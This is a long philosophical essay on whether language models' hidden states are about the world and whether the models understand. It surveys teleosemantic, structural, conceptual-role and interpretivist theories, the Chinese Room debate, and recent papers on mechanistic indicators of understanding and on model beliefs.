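The first and longest stage of a language model's training rewards only predicting the next token. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that for a while most people haven't heard and go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained before the move also goes on answering "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name capitals, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that the first stage of training gives a model the task of prediction, because that stage rewards a probable continuation even if it is false.

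*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) draws a sceptical conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if such models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) gives an example of what the objective encourages. One sentence ends with a chief executive calling a deal "done", and another with a surgeon calling a procedure "done". Just before the last word, roughly the same words could come next in both sentences. Training therefore pushes the model's final hidden state towards features that pick out the next token rather than the meaning of the whole sentence.

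But the task of a whole system doesn't settle what each of its inner states is about. A bookmaker's job is to set odds, but the notes she uses may be about a horse's injured leg. Williams similarly argues that a model that has to imitate somebody who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then depart from them to produce a likely mistake. So a state with the function of tracking real capitals could exist inside a system whose only task is to predict words.

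Predicting symbols can require tracking what produces them. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 50%. After one head, the probability that it is the first coin is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, so the probability of another head is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 76%. You see only heads and tails, but to predict them well you have to keep track of which coin is probably in use.

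*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports an experiment with a more complicated version, in which the hidden state can change from one token to the next. The researchers gave six language models sequences from 40 such processes, chosen because the models predicted them almost as well as possible. After enough tokens, a linear probe could read the probabilities of the hidden states from the models' activity. The models had never trained on these processes, so they must have worked out the probabilities from the sequence they were given. But in the coin example, the probability of the first coin determines the probability of heads, and vice versa, so a probe that can read one can read the other. The probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the state is about the coin or about the next toss.

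Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, strengthens the case that the model's states are about the world. In a common method, people rank several answers to the same question by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second network learns to predict their rankings, and its scores are used to train the language model. An answer can now score lower because it is false. The model's states therefore acquire the function of helping to produce true answers, and they misrepresent when they lead to false ones. Williams agrees that this kind of training gives models a different task.

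However, people can only rank answers by what they believe. If they all think Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will rank "Sydney" above "Canberra". Williams's own test with Kraków then suggests that the training selects answers that people judge to be true. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) makes the related objection that teleosemantics gained its credibility from cases of animals feeding and fleeing, whereas a language model gets its connection to the world from its human raters.

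A defender can reply that raters' beliefs usually depend on the facts. If Poland moved its capital and the raters looked it up, they would start to reward "Kraków". How far training selects for truth may therefore depend on how carefully people check the answers. Some training doesn't rely on raters' beliefs, for example when a program tests whether a model's code works. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model can acquire a temporary function from its prompt. In Patel and Pavlick's test with colour codes, the colours themselves determined whether an answer was correct, although the model's weights didn't change.

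In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add two cases that don't depend on human raters. They suggest that text prediction alone may be enough to fix what a state is about in a strict domain such as a board game, where tracking the board helps a model like Othello-GPT to predict the next move. They also discuss robots whose training joins images, language and movement, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training keeps some of a robot's inner states because they help it to act successfully, which makes these robots more like frogs than earlier language models were. But a reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the inner states of simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a set temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. Teleosemantics assumes that a state is a representation and explains what it is about,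 so we still need a separate standard, such as Ramsey's, to exclude the controller.

### Structures that mirror a domain

A map of the London Underground is about London's stations partly because its lines connect its dots the way the tracks connect the stations. On structural theories, an inner state is likewise about part of the world because relations among such states mirror relations among things. The two sets of relations can differ in kind. In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells are each most active in one place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of route planning, rats use these links between cells to find the shortest path before they set off.

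Williams collects several examples of such mirroring in language models. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' activity for colour words with a standard chart of how similar people find the colours. The match was modest but statistically significant, so words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. Other researchers have found directions in models' activity that put events in the order they happened and places roughly where they are. These models had learned from text, without perceiving the colours or places.

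Matching structures are very easy to find, which is a problem for structural theories. Any five hidden states can be paired with any five cities however we like. If we then call one state "before" another when its city lies further west, this relation among the states perfectly matches the relation among the cities, but only because we defined it that way. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Defenders of structural theories therefore require that the system use the structure, and that its success depend on how good the match is.

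Williams divides this requirement into two. First, the system has to respond to the relations among its own states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and we could match their shades to something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the match has to help explain why the system succeeds. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help explain how frogs catch flies.

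The damaged network shows why the second requirement is hard to apply. By itself, *a* now mirrors the difference between (0, 1) and the other pairs better than it mirrors the difference between alike and unlike pairs. To take success into account, we can ask how changing the match affects it. The table compares three versions of the network on two possible tasks.

| Network | Correct on "Do both pairs show the same relation?" | Correct on "Are both pairs (0, 1), or neither?" |
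|---|---|---|
| Damaged: weight from x1 to h1 is 0 | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| First weight back at 1 | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Weight from x3 to h3 also 0 | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Restoring the first weight makes a match the difference between alike and unlike pairs. This improves the network's performance on the first task and worsens it on the second. So on the structural theory, the damaged network misrepresents (1, 0) only if something has already made comparing relations its task. Williams appeals to training history to determine the task, which brings the structural theory close to teleosemantics.

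Language models raise a further difficulty, because how people use colour words also mirrors the colours. A model may use a structure that matches the statistics of the words, in which case its match with the colours is only a side effect. Williams proposes altering the two matches separately, where they differ, to see which matters more. For example, if "Australia" occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", researchers can move the model's states towards either the real capitals or the common word pairs. If the model has only learned to predict text, the test is which change makes its predictions more accurate, whereas after fine-tuning for truthful answers, the test is which change makes more answers true.

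Existing experiments have done part of this. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that language models sometimes get from a country to its capital by adding a particular list of numbers to a hidden state. Adding the list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" to a state for China changed the output to "Beijing". This suggests that the model responds to relations among its states. But the change had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only moved the right city up the list of likely answers. When Yida Chen and colleagues pushed models' states for cities away from the positions that matched the real map, the models made more mistakes about which countries the cities were in. Williams points out that nobody compared this with a change to the word statistics. These models had also learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have scored how probable the answers were instead of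 whether they were true.

### Meaning as a place in a web of inferences

We can learn what "prime" means from a dictionary, through its connections with "divide", "whole number" and "one", even though nothing in the dictionary looks like a prime number. According to conceptual role theories, a thought's meaning depends on its connections with other thoughts, especially on what someone would infer from it. Ned Block defended a version in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) that combines two factors, a thought's role inside the head and its relation to things in the world.

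This approach suits language models because text contains many of the relations among words. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models probably capture important parts of meaning this way, even without any connection to the objects words refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds "justice" and "quark" as words whose meaning few people learn by looking at an example. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its inner states are related, not from its design, training data or objective. They therefore reject the sceptic's argument from next-token prediction. They also disagree with teleosemantics, which holds that two networks with identical states can differ in content.

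In the damaged network, the second layer still compares a with b, and b still indicates whether the second pair is alike. This comparison makes most sense if a is about whether the first pair is alike. On this view, there is some reason to say that a = 0 means "alike" and is wrong when the first pair is (1, 0).

But suppose we swap the labels, so that 0 means "unlike" and 1 means "alike" for both a and b. The comparison works just as well, because the answer is still "same" when both pairs are alike or both are unlike. The roles of a and b inside the network therefore don't determine which labelling is correct. We could decide by including the inputs, since two equal items give 0, but then we are again relying on what causes the state, which brings back the disjunction problem.

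A language model's web of relations is far larger, so fewer exchanges would leave everything else in place. Coelho Mollo and Millière still object that indefinitely many webs have parts that fit together, so something has to connect at least part of a web to our world to make it about this world and not another. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. They make a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may be entirely a matter of how they combine statements.

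Block's second factor is one answer to this objection. It makes the theory more plausible for words such as "coconut", but it also means that a state's relations to other inner states no longer fix its meaning on their own. Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised another objection in 1992. If every inference affects a thought's meaning, two people with different beliefs hardly ever mean the same thing, and every step of training changes the meaning of every state in a model. Defenders usually answer that meanings can be similar without being identical, but then they need a measure of which differences matter.

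### An octopus on a telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, who may not notice any difference. But the octopus has never come across a coconut, so when she writes about coconuts, it has no way to connect the signal with them. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

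Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus's replies would show that it didn't understand. If the islander met an angry bear and asked how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus would have no idea what to advise. Language models now answer requests like this sensibly, so their replies don't reveal the gap that Bender and Koller expected. The argument about meaning could still be right, because it doesn't depend on the octopus making mistakes.

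"Vector grounding problem" is Coelho Mollo and Millière's name for the problem of how a network's hidden states, which are vectors, or lists of numbers, can be about anything beyond other states. They use another thought experiment to test whether senses would solve it. Millions of people wear an implant from birth that records everything they see, hear and do, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network has far more information about coconuts than a language model, including how they look and feel. But like the language model, it has never been in contact with one, because all its data come from people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that adding pictures or sounds gives a system more information about the world but does not in itself make its states about the world.

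They also argue that contact through other people can be enough. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned about it from people whose knowledge traces back to the uranium itself. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen made a similar argument about names in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they think a language model may inherit the reference of a word from the community that wrote its training text, much as we can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him.

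If this is right, it explains how a model can be wrong about Texas when its training text was wrong too. "Austin" names a particular city in the language the model has learned, and whether that city is the capital doesn't depend on one careless sentence. The theory explains much less about our small network, which has no language. Its builders read its output as "same" or "different", and by that convention its answer to 1000 is wrong. But nobody reads a, so the convention doesn't directly give it content.

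One objection to inherited reference is that a language model may not have the right intentions. On Saul Kripke's account of names, someone first gives a thing its name, and others pass the name on. Each new speaker has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that if a language model intends anything, it intends to predict a token.

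Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think that conditions of this kind are too closely modelled on human beings. They accept externalism, the view that content comes from outside a system, but want to adapt it to things that don't have our kind of mind. In their example, an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit and not of something else. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question. It then tells her that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other examples, the same program might have learned to guess people's politics or favourite films.

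Cappelen and Dever argue that the score can be about credit risk because of this causal history. To choose between theories of content, they suggest asking which one would let the people who interpret a system gain the most knowledge. How this applies to the inside of the network is less clear. Lucie also asks about the number 13,483, which one unit in the middle produced, and the bank answers that it means nothing by itself. The problem we met with fine-tuning also arises here, because SmartCredit may have learned to predict what the assessors would say, including their prejudices, instead of whether someone will repay a loan.

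A system's words can have content that its inner states lack. A printed railway timetable refers to Warsaw, but nothing inside the paper represents the city. For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière require more of a hidden state than a causal chain leading back to the world. Training must also have selected the state because it carried information about the thing in question. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without this kind of grounding. If they could, grounding would explain little about what they do. Williams's proposed experiments could help answer this for particular states, since they test whether a model's success depends on a match with the world or only with words.

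### Content as an interpreter's description

Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption that there is always a hidden fact about what a state means. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that we can predict a system from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would be reasonable for it to do. We predict a chess program's next move in the third way, by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen, rather than by working from voltages. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if this third way of predicting it works reliably.

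His example of a drinks machine resembles our damaged network. The machine accepts American quarters and enters a certain inner state whenever it detects one. A worthless disc of the right size and weight causes the same state by mistake. Now the owner moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight as a quarter. People there want the machine for their own coins, so the same inner state now means "quarter-balboa". Nothing inside the machine has changed, and Dennett saw no deeper fact about exactly when the meaning changed. He thought the same was true of frogs and people, because evolution designed our inner states but left no record of what they were for.

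If we know that someone built the damaged network to compare relations, saying that *a* is sometimes wrong is useful because we then know what to repair. If we only want to predict the network's answers, "the first pair is (0, 1)" works better. Dennett would see no need to choose one of these as the real content. Similarly, treating a language model as believing that Austin is the capital of Texas helps us predict how it will answer many different questions. Describing it as a predictor of text may work better when we want to know why it copies a common mistake.

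This view seems to make content too easy to have. Dennett himself pointed out that we could describe a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He answered that this description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from knowing that the lectern is heavy and still. But we predict the behaviour of chess programs and people much less well if we ignore the pattern in it. In 1991 he argued that this pattern is real, even though it takes an interpreter to describe it. Block's conversation machine remains a problem for Dennett, because treating it as intelligent would let us predict its replies very well.

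The philosopher Frances Egan applies a similar idea to the inner states that scientists study, most recently in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). On her view, the real theory of such a state describes which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. Everyday contents such as "edge" or "face" belong to a gloss, an informal commentary that connects the mathematics with the ability we want to explain. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, a filter takes the brightness of points in an image, blurs it and calculates how sharply it changes. We say the filter detects edges because it helps us see them. In an ear, the same filter would compute the same function but would have nothing to do with edges.

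On Egan's view, the real theory of our network consists of the equations for h1, h2, a and the rest. "Alike" is part of the gloss, which we choose because we want to know how the network compares relations. Someone who wanted to know how it responds to the digits could choose a different gloss. The input-output mapping alone would still leave out how the network gets its answers, but a full causal and mathematical description would leave out nothing about what the network does. Likewise, calling some of Claude's activity "Texas" helps us understand how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, and on Egan's view we needn't ask whether that activity is really about the state or the word.

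Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* explains in more detail how such a description can be useful. If you found a strange computer on a beach, you would probably think of its voltages as 1s and 0s and of its circuits as computing "and" and "or". This lets you use the structure of logic as a model of how the parts affect each other. Researchers have done something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the heavens. They describe one part, a pin in a slot, in terms of the moon's uneven motion. This helps them work out how the part should move, whether or not it represents the moon in any stricter sense.

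Many philosophers object that a gloss can't explain misrepresentation, because a mistake would then exist only relative to what we choose to ask. Egan can accept this for the network and still point out that once we describe a as indicating whether the first pair is alike, we can't also choose whether it is wrong on (1, 0). A harder question is what gives content to the thoughts of the person who provides the gloss. If those thoughts also need an interpreter, the explanation never ends. One solution is to apply the view only to the inner states that cognitive science describes, and to explain the thoughts of whole people in some other way.

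Egan's view partly supports the sceptic, because a complete causal theory of a network doesn't need to mention meaning. But she developed it for brains, so it doesn't support a contrast between networks and us. Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect that training may have given language models contents that divide up the world differently from human concepts, and so are partly or wholly alien to us. Someone who thinks that function or structure fixes content would see this as a discovery about what the model represents, whereas on Egan's view it would mean that none of our ordinary words is a good gloss and that we should keep to the mathematical description.

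## Whether a system that maps inputs to outputs can understand

Even if some of a language model's hidden states are about Texas, the model might understand nothing, just as a car with a working fuel gauge understands nothing about fuel. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers in October 2026 are still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write. The classic sceptical argument is Searle's Chinese Room, which he designed to show that no computer understands anything merely by running a program.

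### The Chinese Room

Searle asks you to imagine that you know no Chinese and are locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book that identifies the symbols only by their shapes. People outside pass in strings of symbols that they call questions, and you follow the rules to pass back strings that they call answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell your answers from a native speaker's, but you still don't understand a word of Chinese. If someone passed in an English question about your age, you would understand it, and Searle thinks the difference is obvious.

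In *Can Computers Think?*, where he returned to the argument some years later, Searle sets it out in premises, roughly as follows.

1. Rules about the shapes and order of symbols, or syntax, completely define a computer program.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics, because thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The story of the room supports the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics. In the room, you have everything a computer gets from running the program, so if following the rules doesn't make you understand Chinese, running the program can't make a computer understand it. The argument depends only on what a program is, so Searle thinks progress in computing makes no difference to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the story "tendentious" because it treats a language with 1.3 billion native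 speakers as unintelligible. But Searle could have used any language the person in the room doesn't know.

You could also run the same-or-different network in this room. You would follow rules such as subtracting the second digit from the first and writing 0 if the result is negative. For the input 1001, you would reach −1.98 before the last step and pass out a 0. People outside would read this as "same", although the rules don't refer to pairs or sameness. In principle, you could run a language model too. If it used a trillion weights for every token, each token would take about two trillion multiplications and additions, or more than 60,000 years at one per second.

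### The whole room, and a robot

The best-known reply is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. On this view, the whole system, including the rule book, the baskets and any notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the whole room has no more way to get from shapes to meanings than the person does. In 1980 he added that the person could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese.

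Defenders of the systems reply say that memorising the rules would create a second system in the person's head, which might understand things that the person doesn't. The person's ignorance is poor evidence against this, because they would be just as ignorant whether or not anything in the process amounted to understanding. For example, someone who runs our network by hand needn't know that h1 + h2 shows whether the first pair is alike, yet if we secretly change that number on their paper, the answer changes as it would on a chip. So the story doesn't refute the systems reply, though the reply gives us no positive reason to think that the room understands.

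Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, looks instead at what the rule book would have to contain. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers. A book that listed every answer would be infinitely long, so a finite book needs a general method for multiplying. Choi measures the difference between a list and a method by what he calls intelligence density:

I = log N / C

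Here N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, and C is the length of its complete description. A table of the 100 products of two single digits, at about 7 bits each, has a C of about 700 bits and an I of about 0.01. As the table grows, I falls towards 0. A multiplication method can produce an unlimited number of products from a description of fixed length, so its I keeps rising as N grows. Choi says such a system knows its domain, whereas a table only memorises it.

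Choi concludes that wherever we can specify which outputs are correct, Searle is wrong to say that syntax is not enough for semantics. But Searle grants that the room answers correctly. He denies that answering correctly is the same as understanding. A measure of how compactly a system produces its answers can't refute this unless we first agree that meaning consists in producing answers compactly. Choi does show that Searle cannot be talking about a mere list, so if Searle is right, even a perfectly general method leaves the room without understanding.

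Another reply puts the program in a robot, so that cameras cause some of its symbols and other symbols move its arms. Searle imagines himself shuffling symbols inside the robot's skull. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives a symbol, but he can't tell that it means "hamburger" because he doesn't know what caused it.

Searle assumes here that the cause of a symbol can contribute to its meaning only if some mind represents that cause. This is false on the causal and teleosemantic theories in the previous two sections, where a frog's state can be about food although no cell in the frog can identify what caused it. A person's neurons also receive signals only from other cells and cannot trace those signals to their source. If one of these theories is right, a robot's states could be about hamburgers. Searle could still reply that having a state about hamburgers is not the same as understanding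 what a hamburger is.

### A gymnasium full of people

In January 1990 *Scientific American* printed an article by Searle together with *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. The Churchlands argued that neural networks transform one pattern of activity into another rather than following rules for manipulating symbols, so an argument about symbols and rules would not apply to them. Searle's answer was the Chinese gym, an imagined gymnasium full of people who do the work of a network's units and together produce the right answers in Chinese. Nobody in the gymnasium understands Chinese, so he concluded that networks don't understand it either.

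The Churchlands replied that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the person does, so a system may understand even if none of its parts do. They also pointed out that a gymnasium is far too small. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with around a thousand connections each, so Searle would need at least 10^14 people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone organised that many people exactly like the neurons of a brain, the Churchlands believe we should assume that the system would think, unless we found evidence against it.

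They are right about parts and wholes, and the same point applies to the person in the original room. Their claim that networks escape the argument altogether is less convincing. Today's networks usually run as programs on ordinary computers, and a person with a rule book could carry out every step. So if the Chinese Room shows that running a program is never enough for understanding, that conclusion applies to networks too.

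The Churchlands' other reply is an argument about light that has the same form as Searle's. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have imagined someone waving a magnet in a dark room. This produces electromagnetic waves but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that electric and magnetic forces are not enough for light. The critic would be wrong, because the waves are of the same kind as light but oscillate too slowly for our eyes to detect, by a factor of about 10^15. The Churchlands think Searle likewise mistakes the limits of what he can imagine for the limits of what is possible.

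Unlike defenders of the systems reply, the Churchlands agree with Searle that the room understands no Chinese. They object that he assumes what he needs to prove, because his premise that "syntax is not enough for semantics" is nearly the same claim as his conclusion that "programs are not enough for minds". This objection seems right, but their comparison with light doesn't show that syntax is enough. Maxwell's equations predicted the speed of light, whereas nobody has a theory that derives understanding from computation in comparable detail.

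### What brains have that programs lack

Searle holds that the brain's physical processes cause minds, so he accepts that meaning can exist in a world of physical causes. He argues that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compares this to engines. If a petrol engine can drive a car at 75 miles an hour, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least as much power. He allows that Martians with green slime in their heads could have minds if the slime had the right powers. A machine that was a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being would presumably think as well.

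Searle therefore rejects premise 2 of the sceptical argument, which says that nothing in a causal mapping from stimuli to responses has meaning. He accepts that a brain turns stimuli into responses by physical causes, and he thinks those causes produce meaning. He objects that a computer program doesn't guarantee the right causes. The same program could run on silicon chips or on old beer cans powered by windmills, and Searle finds it absurd that the beer cans would need to have a mind. So anyone who says that networks can't understand because they consist only of causes can't rely on Searle. They need to say which causes matter and why a computer lacks them.

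Searle supports his view by distinguishing a simulation from the real thing. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no reason why a simulation of thinking should think. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 really does add 2 and 3. The storm example doesn't establish whether understanding is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or like addition, which a good enough simulation performs.

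Searle doesn't say exactly which of the brain's causal powers are needed for understanding. The Churchlands point out that some are irrelevant, since an artificial mind wouldn't need to smell bad when it rots, as a brain does. They think experiments should settle which powers matter. One of their examples is the work of the engineer Carver Mead, who built chips that respond to light and sound much as a cat's retina and a barn owl's inner ear do. The chips contain none of a nervous system's chemicals, so those chemicals aren't necessary for this early stage of processing. But as the Churchlands acknowledge, an artificial retina doesn't see anything, so we learn little from the chips about which causes produce understanding.

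### Three things people mean by understanding

Searle moves freely between understanding, thinking, feeling and being conscious. Before applying any of these arguments to networks, it helps to separate three things that people mean when they say that someone understands a subject:

- **Ability.** They reliably do the right thing across a wide range of new cases.
- **An inner model.** Their ability comes from inner states that reflect how the parts of the subject are connected.
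- **Conscious grasp.** They consciously experience how the parts fit together.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a framework by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, similarly separates accounts of understanding based on ability from those based on inner models. It adds two possible requirements, one about the system's history and one about its experience. A history requirement might explain why an AI therapist that has talked to Alex for months understands Alex, and not another person whose conversations would have put it in exactly the same state.

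Chen and colleagues also ask people to say which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. The system could be a model alone, a model with internet access, or a model together with the person who prompts it. This helps with the Chinese Room, since Searle's example is about the person, while the systems reply is about the person, book and baskets together. It could be that the person doesn't understand Chinese but the larger system does.

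Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between ability and inner models with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula

d = ½ g t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% of the test questions right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Anyone who identifies understanding with this score has to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Anyone who cares about inner models will choose EQUATION, which contains the relation between time and distance that the table only gives examples of. Ability can also favour EQUATION if the test includes enough new cases. For 1.5 seconds, the formula gives about 11 metres, whereas a table for whole seconds gives nothing.

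Being an input-output mapping can hardly prevent a network from having an ability, because whether a system does the right thing in many cases is a matter of which outputs it gives for which inputs.

We cannot tell from a system's input-output mapping whether it has an inner model. The network, the sixteen-row table and the circuit that counts ones all give the same output for each input, but only the network compares the pairs.

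Describing a system as a mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't rule out conscious understanding either. When a mathematician sees why a proof works, her brain is still turning inputs into outputs through physical causes. Concluding that networks have no conscious understanding requires a further premise, such as that only living tissue can be conscious. That premise may be true, but the fact that networks map inputs to outputs doesn't support it.

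Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth can understand this better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. If the improvement comes from the conscious experience of seeing them, a system without experience might lack this kind of understanding but still have other kinds.

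### Whether meanings or word statistics explain the answers

The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus thinks understanding requires more than ability, but she leaves open whether it requires consciousness. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), she argues that a system understands language only if the meanings of its states help explain how it works and what it does. She doubts that language models meet this condition. Because people use words meaningfully, the meanings of words are strongly correlated with where they occur in text. Titus argues that a model responding only to where words occur will therefore produce text that looks meaningful, without itself functioning to mean anything.

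Titus illustrates this with a psychology experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as 31, outspoken and concerned with social justice. Many people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia found in 2017 that simple models of word meaning, which give each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it, make the same mistake. He suggested that people's judgements may work in a similar way. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur near "feminist" more often than near "bank teller", so a model can make this mistake without representing what a feminist is.

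*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* also tries to explain why a model's text seems meaningful, and accepts that readers can gain knowledge from it. This is like learning the time from a clock, which has no intentions.

Titus's explanation works well for these simple word models, but it is harder to apply to large language models. A model that continues a long new text can't look up how often that text has occurred, because it never has. Saying that the model uses word statistics describes what it predicts, but not how. Othello-GPT predicts which moves are likely to come next partly by keeping track of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make the same point about text in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict the next word.

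Titus accepts that experiments on a network's inner states could in principle show that it uses meanings, but only if a causal model with variables for meanings explains the network better than one with variables for word statistics. This is a fair demand, and many experiments don't meet it because they test only one causal model. Williams's proposal to move a network's states towards either real capital cities or commonly paired words would be a better test, since the two explanations make different predictions.

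Titus also argues that the fine-tuning behind ChatGPT did not make it sensitive to meaning. InstructGPT, an earlier model with similar fine-tuning, gave truthful answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But nearly all of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with uninformative ones such as "I have no comment". A higher truthfulness score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives more informative, correct answers. This result is weak evidence about today's models because InstructGPT is several generations old.

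### Concepts, facts and principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a more favourable assessment. It defines understanding as grasping how things are connected, and distinguishes three kinds by what a model has inside it. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature connects many different appearances of the same thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that covers many facts without storing each one.

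Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It becomes active when the model receives a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentions it in any of several languages. It responds most strongly only to that bridge, which suggests that it isn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers held its activity at ten times the usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

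Claude's answer shows that the feature can strongly affect what the model writes. But the feature's activation never reaches ten times its usual maximum without intervention, so we learn less from the experiment about what the feature normally does. Conceptual understanding in this sense may also be easy to attain. A smoke alarm responds in the same way to burning toast and burning curtains, but we wouldn't say it understands fire. Most people would probably expect understanding to include some of the connections that make up the other two kinds.

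As evidence of principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz cite networks that first memorise examples and later develop a general method, such as the networks that do clock arithmetic. They report that a network's inner complexity typically falls during this change, as it should if a short method replaces a long list of memorised examples. These networks are the clearest cases of an inner model that produces an ability, but they are small and each learned a single task.

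According to Beckmann and Queloz, the same language model may repeat a memorised passage, follow a shallow rule and use a general method, sometimes for the same question. They therefore think we should ask which mechanism produces a particular answer rather than whether language models understand in general. A model could understand addition on a clock in this sense and still answer most questions about history from memory.

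### Beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into whether the models have inner representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They go through the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet important conditions from each. They find the evidence about dispositions to act much less clear.

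Action matters because beliefs and desires guide it together. If you believe it is raining and want to stay dry, you will probably take an umbrella. A model may have an inner state that represents Austin as the capital of Texas, but that state isn't obviously a belief unless it can guide the model towards some goal in a similar way. Goldstein and Levinstein see the best evidence for such goals in programs that let a language model work on a task over many steps. A coding agent can divide a large task into parts, write code and test it. When a test fails and the agent changes its plan, it is natural to say that it believes the code still has an error and wants to correct it.

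Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. The agents they describe get their goals from a user and don't remember earlier sessions. Small changes in a question's wording can also lead a model to behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see a single set of goals behind its behaviour. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different behaviour in different conversations. They don't think the evidence settles the matter.

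If Dennett is right about what beliefs are, we could tell whether a network has beliefs from a sufficiently complete input-output mapping, without inspecting its hidden states. But on that view, Block's conversation machine might have beliefs too.

### Failures and high scores

Critics often cite failures at particular tasks as evidence that networks don't understand. Titus mentions that DALL-E 2, a 2022 image generator, failed in ten attempts to draw a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car above a toaster. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the trouble that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had with simple variants of a logic puzzle about what other people know. Neither result shows what current models can do, and some predictions of failure, such as Bender and Koller's about the angry bear, have already turned out wrong.

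*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews studies in which language models solve tasks that people once thought required humanlike cognition, including some that involve symbolic reasoning and other people's beliefs. It also discusses failures that reveal differences between models and people. The recent translation results are also mixed, with very high scores but also mistakes such as using the feminine Czech noun for two nurses who must be men.

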